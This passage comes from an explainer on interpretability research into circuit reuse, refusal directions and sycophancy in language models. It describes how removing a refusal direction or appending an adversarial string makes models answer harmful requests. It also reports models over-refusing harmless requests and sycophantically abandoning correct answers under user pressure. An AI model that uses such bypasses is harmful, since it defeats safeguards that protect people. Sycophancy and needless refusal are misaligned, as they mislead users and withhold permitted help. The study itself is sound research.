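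Smaller regions were more selective, with a factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimeters wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimeters wide. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018) describes a later approach, which is to test whether activity predicts the mental process across many studies, because within a single study a researcher might only be detecting that study's task.

### Consistency and specificity

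In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked a similar question about circuits in language models. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with up to 4 billion parameters.

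For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every component affects the right answer and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consists of the components kept in at least half of the examples. They did this first with attention heads and whole multilayer perceptrons (234 to 1,188 per model), then with the individual neurons inside the perceptrons (at least 229,000 per model).

A circuit is consistent if the same components recur from one example to the next. Li and Subramani measured this as the average share of an example's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. A circuit is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. If Δ(A, B) is the fall in accuracy on task *A* after setting the circuit for task *B* to zero, the specificity gap is

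gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − (average of Δ(A, B) over the other five tasks B).

The table gives results for two ways of estimating a component's effect. EAP-IG refines the gradient method EAP, and RelP replaces the ordinary gradient with a different signal.

| Unit | Method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and perceptrons | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and perceptrons | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
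| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components were thus consistent but hardly specific, while circuits made of neurons were the reverse. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced activity with averages instead of zeros.

Some of the overlap between tasks was unavoidable. In the smaller Gemma model, the top 10% is 24 components, and with EAP-IG an average of 20 to 24 of them were perceptrons. The model has only 26 perceptrons, so two circuits with 22 perceptrons each must share at least 18, whatever their tasks. The Llama and Qwen models have many more heads, and heads made up most of their circuits, but their EAP-IG gaps were still only −0.6 to 2.7 points.

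A gap near zero could also mean that removing any of these circuits damages the model so broadly that task-specific parts are hidden. Li and Subramani therefore compared circuits in pairs and removed only the components that one had and the other lacked. For most tasks, this harmed other tasks about as much as, or more than, the circuit's own task. For addition, however, removing the exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so some whole components are fairly specific to addition.

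The choice of method mattered more than the choice of task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Any exact figure for reuse therefore reflects the search method as much as the model. The contrast between components and neurons is more reliable because it appeared with both methods.

### What the shared components do

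Seventeen components of Llama-3.2-3B appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were multilayer perceptrons, whose role Li and Subramani did not analyze, and three were attention heads. One head sent 76% of its attention to the start-of-text marker, which carries no information about the task. Another attended to the parts of the prompt that mattered for each task: the digits in addition, the true and false values in logic, and the names in indirect object identification. This head seems to do one general job that many tasks need.

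In 2024 Merullo and colleagues reported that the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about colored objects. A figure this high is weak evidence that the two tasks use the same algorithm unless unrelated tasks overlap much less, and Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions. Earlier researchers had treated shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm.

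Two tasks can also use the same component for different computations. Each perceptron in the smaller Gemma model has 9,216 neurons, and two tasks might depend on different neurons within it. The low overlap between neuron circuits suggests that this is common. Only the two sets of science questions shared many neurons.

Sparse autoencoder features gave similar results to neurons. In the smaller Gemma model, feature circuits had an average consistency of 17%, compared with 9% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for whole components. Their specificity gap was 28% of the original accuracy, almost the same as for neurons. The feature circuits were only partly specific, since removing a task's own circuit eliminated 55% to 72% of the accuracy on the color and science questions, but removing another task's circuit also eliminated 26% to 31% of the accuracy on those questions and on addition.

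Low consistency may not mean that a behavior has many mechanisms. In indirect object identification, removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing the top features of each individual example made the right name at least 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. A feature for "Mary" and a feature for "John" could play the same role in one mechanism.

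### Grammar and reasoning

Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain has a language network that responds to grammar and word meaning but not to arithmetic or reasoning. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for a similar division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families.

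Five of their tasks were formal, meaning they test the form of language. The model had to make a verb agree with its subject, choose "he" or "she", use words like "ever" correctly, form the plural of an invented noun, and name the category a word belongs to (roses are flowers). The five functional tasks required reasoning, knowledge or keeping track of a situation. They were indirect object identification, remembering which box holds an object, remembering an object's color, choosing a year later than a given one, and naming a country's capital.

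For each task, Hanna and colleagues found the smallest EAP-IG circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. For each pair of circuits, they measured what fraction of the edges in either circuit appeared in both. They then tested transfer by measuring each circuit's faithfulness on the other circuit's task. A score of 1 again means the circuit matches the full model.

| Pair of tasks | Median edge overlap | Median transfer |
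|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Formal circuits overlapped with one another only slightly more than with functional ones, so the edge overlaps are not evidence of a separate network for grammar. Nearly all the overlaps were well above chance, though. The average circuit contained 0.7% to 3% of a model's edges, and two random circuits with 2% each would overlap by about 0.01. Some related tasks overlapped more than others. The average was 0.27 among the three tasks about people and objects in a situation, and the overlap was 0.43 between naming a country's capital and the reverse task.

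Shared grammar is unlikely to explain most of the overlap between the functional and formal circuits, even though both kinds of task are written in sentences. The researchers added two tasks without sentences, arithmetic in symbols and repeating a random token, and the circuits for these still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal circuits.

Transfer separated the groups better. When the researchers clustered tasks by which circuits performed them best, the five formal tasks formed their own group, including when the circuits were made of whole components or of neurons. But a typical formal circuit recovered only about a tenth of the performance on another formal task, far less than we would expect if the tasks shared a common grammar mechanism. The test can also overstate similarity, because a circuit may score well by leaving out parts that work against the right answer.

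Every perceptron was in every circuit, and most of the edges common to all circuits ran from one perceptron to another. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone" (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron) and think it accounts for most of the overlap. But when they excluded the backbone, the circuits shrank to half their size or less while the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Whatever the backbone's share of the overlap, if a perceptron takes part in every task, knowing that it takes part in a task doesn't help identify the task or, in Poldrack's terms, change the odds.

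### NeuroCogMap and its descriptions

Single features are small and numerous, so some researchers group them into larger units. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped sparse autoencoder features that responded to similar sentences. This produced 270 groups in the smaller Gemma model, which they call parcels after the regions on brain maps. Another language model named and described each parcel using keywords and up to 50 examples that strongly activated it. The names include "Country Identification" and "Legal-Moral Evaluation".

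The parcel descriptions predicted which parcels would be most active on 40 datasets that weren't used to write the descriptions, and did so better than descriptions based on random groups of features. This shows that a parcel tends to be active on material that fits its description, but it may be active on other material too.

Sun and colleagues also steered each parcel while the model answered up to 100 factual questions. They counted a steered answer as a success if it was closer in meaning to the parcel's description than the original answer was. Parcels with higher success rates tended to change the output more.

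This scoring makes success fairly easy. When the researchers tried several steering strengths, they kept the highest score for each example, and they left out examples where the text did not change. If a meaningless change had an independent 50% chance of moving an answer closer to the parcel's description at each of four strengths, at least one would succeed 94% of the time. The score also compares the answer only with the parcel's own description. A parcel that made the model mention more places would succeed as "Country Identification" even if it fit another parcel's name, "Geographic Retrieval", just as well.

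In a second, better-controlled experiment, Sun and colleagues linked parcels to 45 broad capabilities, such as verification and causal reasoning, and then suppressed the parcels. Suppressing linked parcels lowered the probability of the right answer more than suppressing unrelated ones did. Similarly, suppressing a parcel harmed the capabilities linked to it more than unrelated ones. However, the links were based partly on how much steering or suppressing each parcel had changed the model's answers. A parcel that the model needs for almost everything could therefore be linked to many capabilities and then pass the test.

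These experiments show that parcels influence the output, often in a direction that fits their descriptions. They do not establish that a parcel is specific to the behavior it is described as supporting. Showing this for the "Country Identification" parcel would require evidence that suppressing it impairs the model's ability to identify countries much more than its performance on other tasks of similar difficulty. Sun and colleagues describe capabilities as distributed and do not claim to have found separate modules.

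In their data, the "Country Identification" parcel was more active when the model gave false answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but more active when it gave true answers on NQ-Open, a set of plain factual questions. Its activity therefore can't be used as a warning sign of false answers on both sets. The parcel may well be doing the same thing in both cases, retrieving facts about countries, which helps with a plain question and can mislead on a trick question.

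### How much reuse there is

Different tasks share most of their perceptrons, some of their attention heads, and few of their edges, neurons or features. Part of this pattern follows from the choice of unit. Two tasks that need the same perceptron share that component but may share none of the many edges that lead out of it, so counting edges will usually show less overlap than counting components.

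The choice of unit does not fully explain the difference between the studies. When Hanna and colleagues counted whole components, most pairs of tasks still had low overlap, whereas Li and Subramani found 56% overlap using the same type of attribution method. The studies used different tasks, models and rules for deciding what belongs in a circuit, and neither shows which of these differences matters most. Neither tested models with more than 8 billion parameters, and larger models may have room for more specialized parts.

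Smaller units in language models are more specific, as Poldrack found for small brain regions, but the smallest units also vary most from one example to the next. A whole perceptron is active during nearly every task, so monitoring it does little to identify a particular one. A monitor limited to a few neurons or features may miss many examples of the task it was built to detect.

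## Is refusal one mechanism or several?

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as for help with a crime. In 2024 this behavior seemed to depend on one direction in a model's activity. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's average activity on harmful instructions with its average activity on harmless ones. Each difference between a harmful and a harmless average gives a direction, and for each model they selected one that strongly affected refusal and changed little else.

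"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" uses "mediated" to mean that one direction in a model's activations is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. When the direction was removed, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. When it was added, they refused harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed most scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so it seems fairly specific to refusal. Only TruthfulQA scores fell consistently, and some of that test's questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which a model might refuse to discuss anyway.

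The direction also mattered when nobody intervened on the model's activity. Arditi and colleagues studied a string of text that stopped one small model from refusing when it was appended to a harmful request. Adding the string lowered activity along the direction to about the level for harmless requests, whereas adding random text of the same length left it high.

Another result suggests that the direction is not always necessary for refusal. Llama 2 70B received a different set of 159 harmful requests along with its default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety guidelines. Even without the direction, it gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of the requests, so something else seems to have kept it from complying.

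Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and leave open whether the direction represents refusal, harm or danger. Their result also doesn't establish that refusal has only one mechanism. If several mechanisms passed their outputs along the same direction, removing it would disable them all.

### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions that control refusal. They used an optimizer to search for directions that have the same two effects but leave the answers to harmless requests alone. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of them. A cone contains every direction of the form

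r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

where the *b*s are at right angles to one another. In two dimensions, a cone is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows. All the models had cones of up to five dimensions, although directions sampled from the larger cones were less reliable, especially in small models.

Directions at right angles need not belong to separate mechanisms. If *v* and *r* are perpendicular and have length one, removing *v* from the activity *x* does not change the amount along *r*:

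r · (x − (v · x)v) = r · x.

This is true only at the point of removal, because later components work with the altered activity and may write less along *r*. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other later in the model.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one doesn't change how strongly the model's activity points along the other at any stage of the computation. The optimizer found several directions that nearly met this criterion and still affected refusal more than random directions did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them had more effect than removing one. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that refusal has multiple independent mechanisms.

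The added effect of removing several directions is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a single mechanism that sums several signals, like the earlier example with ten components, would also produce fewer refusals with each signal an experimenter removes.

Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they optimized all the directions for the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. An optimizer may also find ways to control refusal that the model does not normally use, which was the objection to the sheaves in GPT-2 Small. To address this concern, the researchers showed that some input texts suppress one of the independent directions and sometimes prevent refusal. But they had optimized those texts to suppress that direction, so the model may not use it when responding to ordinary requests.

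### Recognizing harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, asked what the refusal direction represents. A model usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, which makes it hard to tell a signal for harm from a signal for refusal. They therefore looked at the harmful requests the model answered and the harmless ones it refused.

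The result depended on the position in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, the model's activity reflected whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer still resembled other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, activity reflected whether the model was about to answer or refuse, so the same request resembled others that the model answered.

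Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and compared it with the refusal direction. The usual measure for this is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where |u| is the length of *u*. In a plane, let *u* be the arrow (1, 0), which points right, and *v* the arrow (0.5, 0.87), which has the same length and points 60° above it. Their cosine similarity is 0.5. It would be 1 if they pointed the same way and 0 if they were perpendicular. According to Zhao and colleagues, the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 was only about 0.1, an angle of 84°.

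Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers designed a task to distinguish their effects. They told the model what a user wanted, such as to make a cake, and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether this could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer about the cake from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

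The cake example is better evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction. "Certainly" is not a word of refusal, so the harmfulness direction must have affected something other than the tendency to refuse. But "No" is both the right answer about a cake and a typical word of refusal, so it is weaker evidence about what the refusal direction does. When the question concerned a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The model is unlikely to have started treating bombs as harmless, so the direction probably just promotes words of refusal. The author's comments on the forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* describe mixed results in a variant of the task, where the model sometimes ignored the question and declined to answer.

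The distinction between harmfulness and refusal has practical uses. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusal, suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. A detector that used Qwen2's harmfulness signal recognized 75% of the jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a moderation model. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that couples the two signals to make models safer.

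Recognizing harm and refusing thus look like two steps in a sequence. This is not degeneracy, because both steps have to happen. But if refusing is a separate step, recognizing something other than harm could also lead to it.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared refusals that have different reasons. They drew prompts from four benchmarks and sorted them into 11 kinds:

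- Six kinds concern safety or policy. Two cover harmful requests in general, and the others cover hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice.
- Two concern the model's limits. Some prompts ask for things it cannot do, such as transcribing audio, and others treat it as a person.
- Two concern requests that are incomplete or too ambiguous to answer.
- One is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request that sounds dangerous. But according to the paper's appendix, the prompts that stood for refusal here were the unsafe ones from the over-refusal benchmark, so this is better understood as another safety direction.

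Joad and colleagues studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat. For each kind of prompt that a model should not simply comply with, they subtracted the average activity on 32 harmless prompts from the average on 32 prompts of that kind to get a direction. Repeating this with fresh prompts of the same kind gave nearly the same direction, with average similarities of at least 0.95.

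Directions for different kinds of refusal were less alike. Joad and colleagues give 0.4 to 0.6 as the typical similarity, but in Gemma, 26 of the 55 pairs were above 0.6 and 11 were below 0.4. Similarity ranged from −0.06, between over-refusal and incomplete requests, to 0.92, between hate speech and crime. The directions formed two groups, one for safety and policy and the other for the model's limits and unclear requests.

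Two kinds of refusal may have nothing in common even if their directions have a similarity of 0.5. That is far more than chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but it could come from the shared starting point alone. Joad and colleagues used the same pool of harmless prompts for ten of the 11 kinds. If the averages for two kinds of refusal and for the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless average to the other two then meet at 60°, which gives a similarity of 0.5.

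*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for a shared component. It gives each kind of refusal its own harmless comparison, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. A set might include requests for the phone number of a fictional person, which the model cannot know, and of a real private person, which it should not give out. Each request is paired with a similar one that the model could answer. In six models, the direction for refusals due to lack of knowledge and the one for safety refusals had a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79.

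Son and colleagues trained one probe to detect safety refusals and another to detect knowledge refusals. The safety probe was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but the knowledge probe was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and that later features specify why. The probes show that the two kinds of refusal share information, but not that the model uses that information.

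These directions may not track refusal at all. In another experiment, Joad and colleagues compared harmless prompts that a model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. The resulting direction had a similarity of only about 0.1 to the main one, which contrasts refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones. The main direction therefore seems to reflect the difference between harmful and harmless requests more than refusal in general. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly reports that one direction can describe refusals of harmful requests, while refusals of harmless ones vary with the task and involve more dimensions.

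### Strengthening a direction

If the 11 directions belonged to separate mechanisms, we might expect strengthening one to affect mainly its own kind of request. Joad and colleagues tested each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of each set. In Gemma, strengthening any of the directions made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. The other two models gave similar results. The one clear exception was in Qwen, where strengthening the direction for incomplete requests left both rates at about half.

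This uniformity is partly a ceiling effect, because two directions that both produce refusal nearly every time cannot differ much in their refusal rates. With a weaker intervention in Gemma, refusal of harmless prompts ranged from 47% to 100%, depending on the direction. The safety and policy directions raised the refusal rate fastest.

The reasons the models gave for refusing also differed. Joad and colleagues steered the models on harmful requests they already refused and had another language model classify the reason in each reply. The table gives the most common reason for four of the directions, with its share of the 25 replies.

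| Direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as a person | Model's limits, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
| Incomplete request | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| Unsupported request | Model's limits, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Model's limits, 84% |
| General safety | Safety, 100% | Safety, 80% | Safety, 100% |

For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model might reply that it was only a text-based AI and couldn't steal anything. The differences between directions were clearest in Gemma. In Llama, safety was the most common reason for refusing for nine of the 11 directions, perhaps because all the test requests were harmful.

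The directions might instead reflect the topics of the prompts. To test this, Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, then used the rewritten prompts to compute new directions for Gemma. When they changed the kind of refusal from safety to the model's limits, the number of refusals that gave the intended reason rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. In the other five changes they tested, it rose by at most seven or fell slightly. So the reason for refusing can affect a direction independently of topic, but the evidence comes mainly from one case.

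Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found a related effect in Gemma-2-9B-IT. They asked the model questions about its own instructions, such as "What is your system prompt?", while adding a direction for harmful requests. The model still refused most of the questions, but words related to danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size produced 1.1 to 2.2.

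### Removing a direction

Removing directions gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues removed one direction at a time and tested the models on refusals of all 11 kinds. This stopped more than half of the refusals in only two of 33 combinations of model and direction. They report that removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals, which they take as evidence of a shared core.

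The appendix does not fully support those figures, as the table shows. Each percentage is the share of refusals that stopped.

| Direction | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual kinds, lowest to highest | 0.9% to 73.5% | 14.1% to 39.1% | 0.0% to 14.1% |
| Mixture of all kinds, according to the main text | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |
| Mixture of all kinds, average of five samples in the appendix | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |

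In the appendix, the 87.1% for Qwen comes from a direction built from one dataset of safety prompts, not from a mixture. The figures for Llama and Gemma are the best of five results with a filtered selection of prompts. Results with that selection averaged 65.5% in Llama and 78.9% in Gemma. A single direction can therefore affect most refusals in these models, but one built from an ordinary mixture usually affects fewer than half.

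The paper also seems inconsistent about the safety direction. Joad and colleagues write in the main text that removing it eliminates most safety refusals and leaves many of the others, but in their main table, removing the general safety direction stops only 1.8% to 14.1% of all refusals. They don't say which direction the text describes, but it is probably a different one from the direction in the table. The direction behind Qwen's 87.1% came from the same safety dataset as the one in the table, but from a different selection of prompts, and it behaves much as the text describes. In Gemma, removing it stopped 95.7% of safety and policy refusals and 25.0% of the rest.

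In Gemma, the general safety direction in the main table stopped only 2.5% of safety and policy refusals, and the direction for incomplete requests stopped no refusals of any kind. A direction that fails even on its own kind of request is not evidence that different kinds of refusal have different mechanisms. Better prompts might have produced a direction that transferred well.

The more effective safety direction allows a fairer test, and the results vary by model. In Qwen, ablating it stopped 92.4% of safety and policy refusals and 75.7% of refusals of impossible or unclear requests, which suggests that the two groups share much of their mechanism. The figures for Llama were 64.5% and 53.3%. Gemma had by far the largest gap, so its refusals of impossible or unclear requests seem to depend largely on something other than this direction. Some of the remaining refusals might also have come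 from components that compensate after an ablation, like the backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

### A shared core with a tail

Strengthening almost any direction causes refusal, but removing one often does little. Simple geometry can produce both results. Suppose two directions are 60° apart, and the model refuses whenever its activity is high enough along an axis midway between them. One step along either direction moves the activity 0.87 steps along the middle axis, so a strong enough push along either will cause refusal. If a request has moved the activity one step along the first direction and the experimenter removes the second, the activity along the middle axis falls from 0.87 to 0.43, which may still be enough for refusal.

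Joad and colleagues give a similar explanation in terms of features. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. In their account, every kind of refusal uses a core of shared features and a tail of features specific to that kind. A direction for any kind contains part of the core, so strengthening that direction leads to refusal, while the tail influences the reason the model gives. Steering with only ten features per kind also increased refusal, and random features had much weaker effects.

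They measured the core in Gemma by listing the 1,000 features that best separated refused from answered prompts for each kind. Between 878 and 893 features were on all 11 lists, depending on which part of the model they examined. That overlap may be misleading, because the same rarely active features, which may have little to do with refusal, could fill much of every list. In a similar autoencoder that Khindkar and Povarova used for the same model, only about 91 of some 16,000 features are active at a time. The overlap among each kind's ten strongest features would be more informative.

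The shared features may not represent refusal itself. The annotators labeled one as being about harmful public messages when they used prompts from all the datasets, but about unsupported media when they used only prompts about the model's limits.

### Three readings

The results are compatible with different amounts of sharing:

- **One mechanism with many triggers.** Different parts of the model detect harm, missing information or an impossible task, and all of them feed a single decision to refuse.
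- **Several mechanisms with a common last step.** Each kind of refusal has its own decision, and only the step that turns a decision into a refusal is shared.
- **Several full mechanisms.** Each kind has its own path all the way from the request to the reply.

Spelling rules and whole-word recognition are different mechanisms for reading aloud, but both end in the same movements of the mouth. A person who cannot make those movements cannot read "mint" aloud by either route, yet the routes are still two mechanisms. The copying head that GPT-2 Small uses for both name orders is a similar shared step.

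Son and colleagues propose that models commit first and specify later. This fits the view that refusal is one mechanism with many triggers, because the commitment is shared. The large effect of the safety direction on other refusals in Qwen also fits this view. But the 2024 result does not favor it over the view that separate mechanisms share a last step, since removing that step would also stop every refusal.

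A shared last step would explain why Zhao and colleagues could separate harm from refusal, and why strengthening the directions for different kinds of refusal has similar effects. But this step cannot be identical in every case, because the directions also affect the reason a model gives. Information about the reason must reach the reply along with the decision to refuse.

Khindkar and Povarova argue for separate circuits, based on a double dissociation between refusals of harmful requests and refusals to discuss the model's instructions. When they ablated features associated with harmful requests, refusals of those requests fell from 100% to 55%, while refusals to discuss the instructions stayed at 100%. Ablating features associated with questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Each test used at most 20 prompts, and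 most of the refusals to discuss the instructions turned into vaguer deflections rather than real answers.

Their result would also be expected if the two sets of features triggered a shared step, since removing one trigger should affect only its own kind of request. Khindkar and Povarova reject this possibility because the two sets mattered at different depths in the model, but triggers for a shared step can also work at different depths. When the researchers ablated the features for harmful requests late in the model, the model became more compliant with both kinds of request, which fits a shared last step. They attribute this to the late features' role in producing the language of refusal.

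The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found could also belong to several full mechanisms, but nobody has shown that any of these can produce a refusal with the others disabled. A common last step or a shared decision seems more likely than fully separate mechanisms, at least in models of this size. Gemma is the most likely exception, because it still refused many impossible or unclear requests with the safety direction removed.

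Requests with two reasons for refusal would help distinguish the readings. For example, a user might ask a text-only model to phone someone and threaten them, which is both harmful and impossible. If either trigger is enough, the model should still refuse after an experimenter disables one of them, just as a reader who has lost one route can still read "mint". Requests that are only slightly harmful and slightly unclear could show whether the decision is shared. Two weak reasons could add up to a refusal if the model makes a single decision, but neither would be enough if it decides on each separately.

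## Is sycophancy one mechanism or several?

Sycophancy in a language model is excessive agreement with a user, or flattery, usually at the expense of accuracy. The word covers quite different behaviors. If a user writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks, the model might answer 5, although it would otherwise have answered 6. If a user keeps insisting that modern art is the greatest form of art, the model might drop its neutral position and agree. A model might also flatter a user, for example by calling a mathematics professor brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18.

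Some researchers use "sycophancy" even more broadly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that counted it as sycophancy to endorse a user's actions in a personal conflict, support the user's political views, or accept how the user frames a situation. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) also includes going along with a user's emotional state.

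Models are more sycophantic in some situations than in others. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models and found more sycophancy on subjective questions than on questions with a right answer. The source of the suggestion can matter too. When Qwen-2.5-7B answered without reasoning first, it gave up a correct answer 38% of the time if the user suggested a wrong one, and 84% of the time if the prompt attributed the suggestion to an authority such as a Stanford professor. In Llama-3.1-8B, both figures were 51%. A single mechanism could produce such differences by responding more strongly to some cues than to others.

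### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, studied three behaviors by looking inside models. Sycophantic agreement means repeating a user's false claim, and genuine agreement means repeating a true one. Sycophantic praise means giving the user exaggerated compliments, whether or not the claim is true. The questions concerned arithmetic and simple facts, such as which country a city is in. To rule out ignorance as the reason for repeating a false claim, they kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user made no claim.

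They computed a direction for each behavior, as Arditi and colleagues had for refusal. To do this, they compared examples with and without the behavior. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine similarity between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99 in the early layers, fell to about 0.07 at layer 25, and rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction's cosine similarity with each of the other two stayed below 0.2. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

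Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents the three behaviors separately. But the two kinds of agreement could diverge in this way even if the model has only one mechanism for agreeing. Suppose its activity reflects whether a reply agrees with the user (+1 or −1 on one axis) and whether the reply is true (+*t* or −*t* on another). If all four combinations are equally common, the direction for sycophantic agreement is proportional to (1, −t) and the direction for genuine agreement to (1, t). Their cosine similarity is

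(1 − t²) / (1 + t²).

This equals 0.99 when *t* is 0.07, and 0.07 when *t* is 0.93. The directions would therefore separate as the truth signal grew stronger from layer to layer, while the agreement signal stayed the same for true and false claims.

Vennemeyer and colleagues used steering to test what the directions do, adding those for sycophantic agreement and praise and subtracting the one for genuine agreement. The table shows how much the targeted behavior changed, in percentage points averaged over layers. The figure in brackets is the largest change in either of the other two behaviors.

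| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The side effects are small, but the test could hardly have detected some of them. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered models repeated nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. Genuine agreement therefore had almost no room to rise when the sycophantic direction was added, and sycophantic agreement had almost no room to fall when the genuine direction was subtracted, even if each direction affected agreement of every kind. A single mechanism for agreeing could thus have produced much the same figures for the two kinds of agreement.

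A harder set of 2,451 prompts avoids most of this problem, because unsteered Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers. Subtracting the sycophantic direction lowered that share by 4.5 points and adding it raised the share by 2.9, while genuine agreement moved by at most 0.2 points. Adding the genuine direction raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. So the two directions have different effects, though small ones. The account with one agreement signal and one truth signal also predicts this difference. Adding (1, −t) makes the model more inclined to agree and less inclined to say what is true. Both changes make it more likely to repeat a false claim, but they work against each other when the claim is true.

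Praise is easier to separate from agreement, since a reply can contain either without the other. However, the researchers wrote the compliments into the example replies, and they measured the effect of steering by having the model complete a sentence beginning "you are". The direction may therefore represent complimentary language rather than whatever leads a model to flatter someone in ordinary conversation. Even if praise and agreement have different mechanisms, that would not be degeneracy, because they are different behaviors that are both called sycophancy.

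Earlier researchers had steered "sycophancy" with one direction, which is possible even if it has several mechanisms. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with each component. If two components are perpendicular and equally strong, for example, their average has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so steering along the average affects both.

### Giving way on facts and on opinions

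Agreeing with a false claim and agreeing with an opinion are more alike than agreement and praise. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested whether the two have separate internal representations, using double dissociation as the standard. In every conversation, the user made a claim, the assistant corrected it or declined to take the user's side, and the user objected with a phrase such as "No, that's not true." The model being studied then wrote the next reply. In one example, the user had claimed that the Nile flows into Lake Victoria. After the objection, Gemma-3-12B apologized for its correct answer and said it was malfunctioning.

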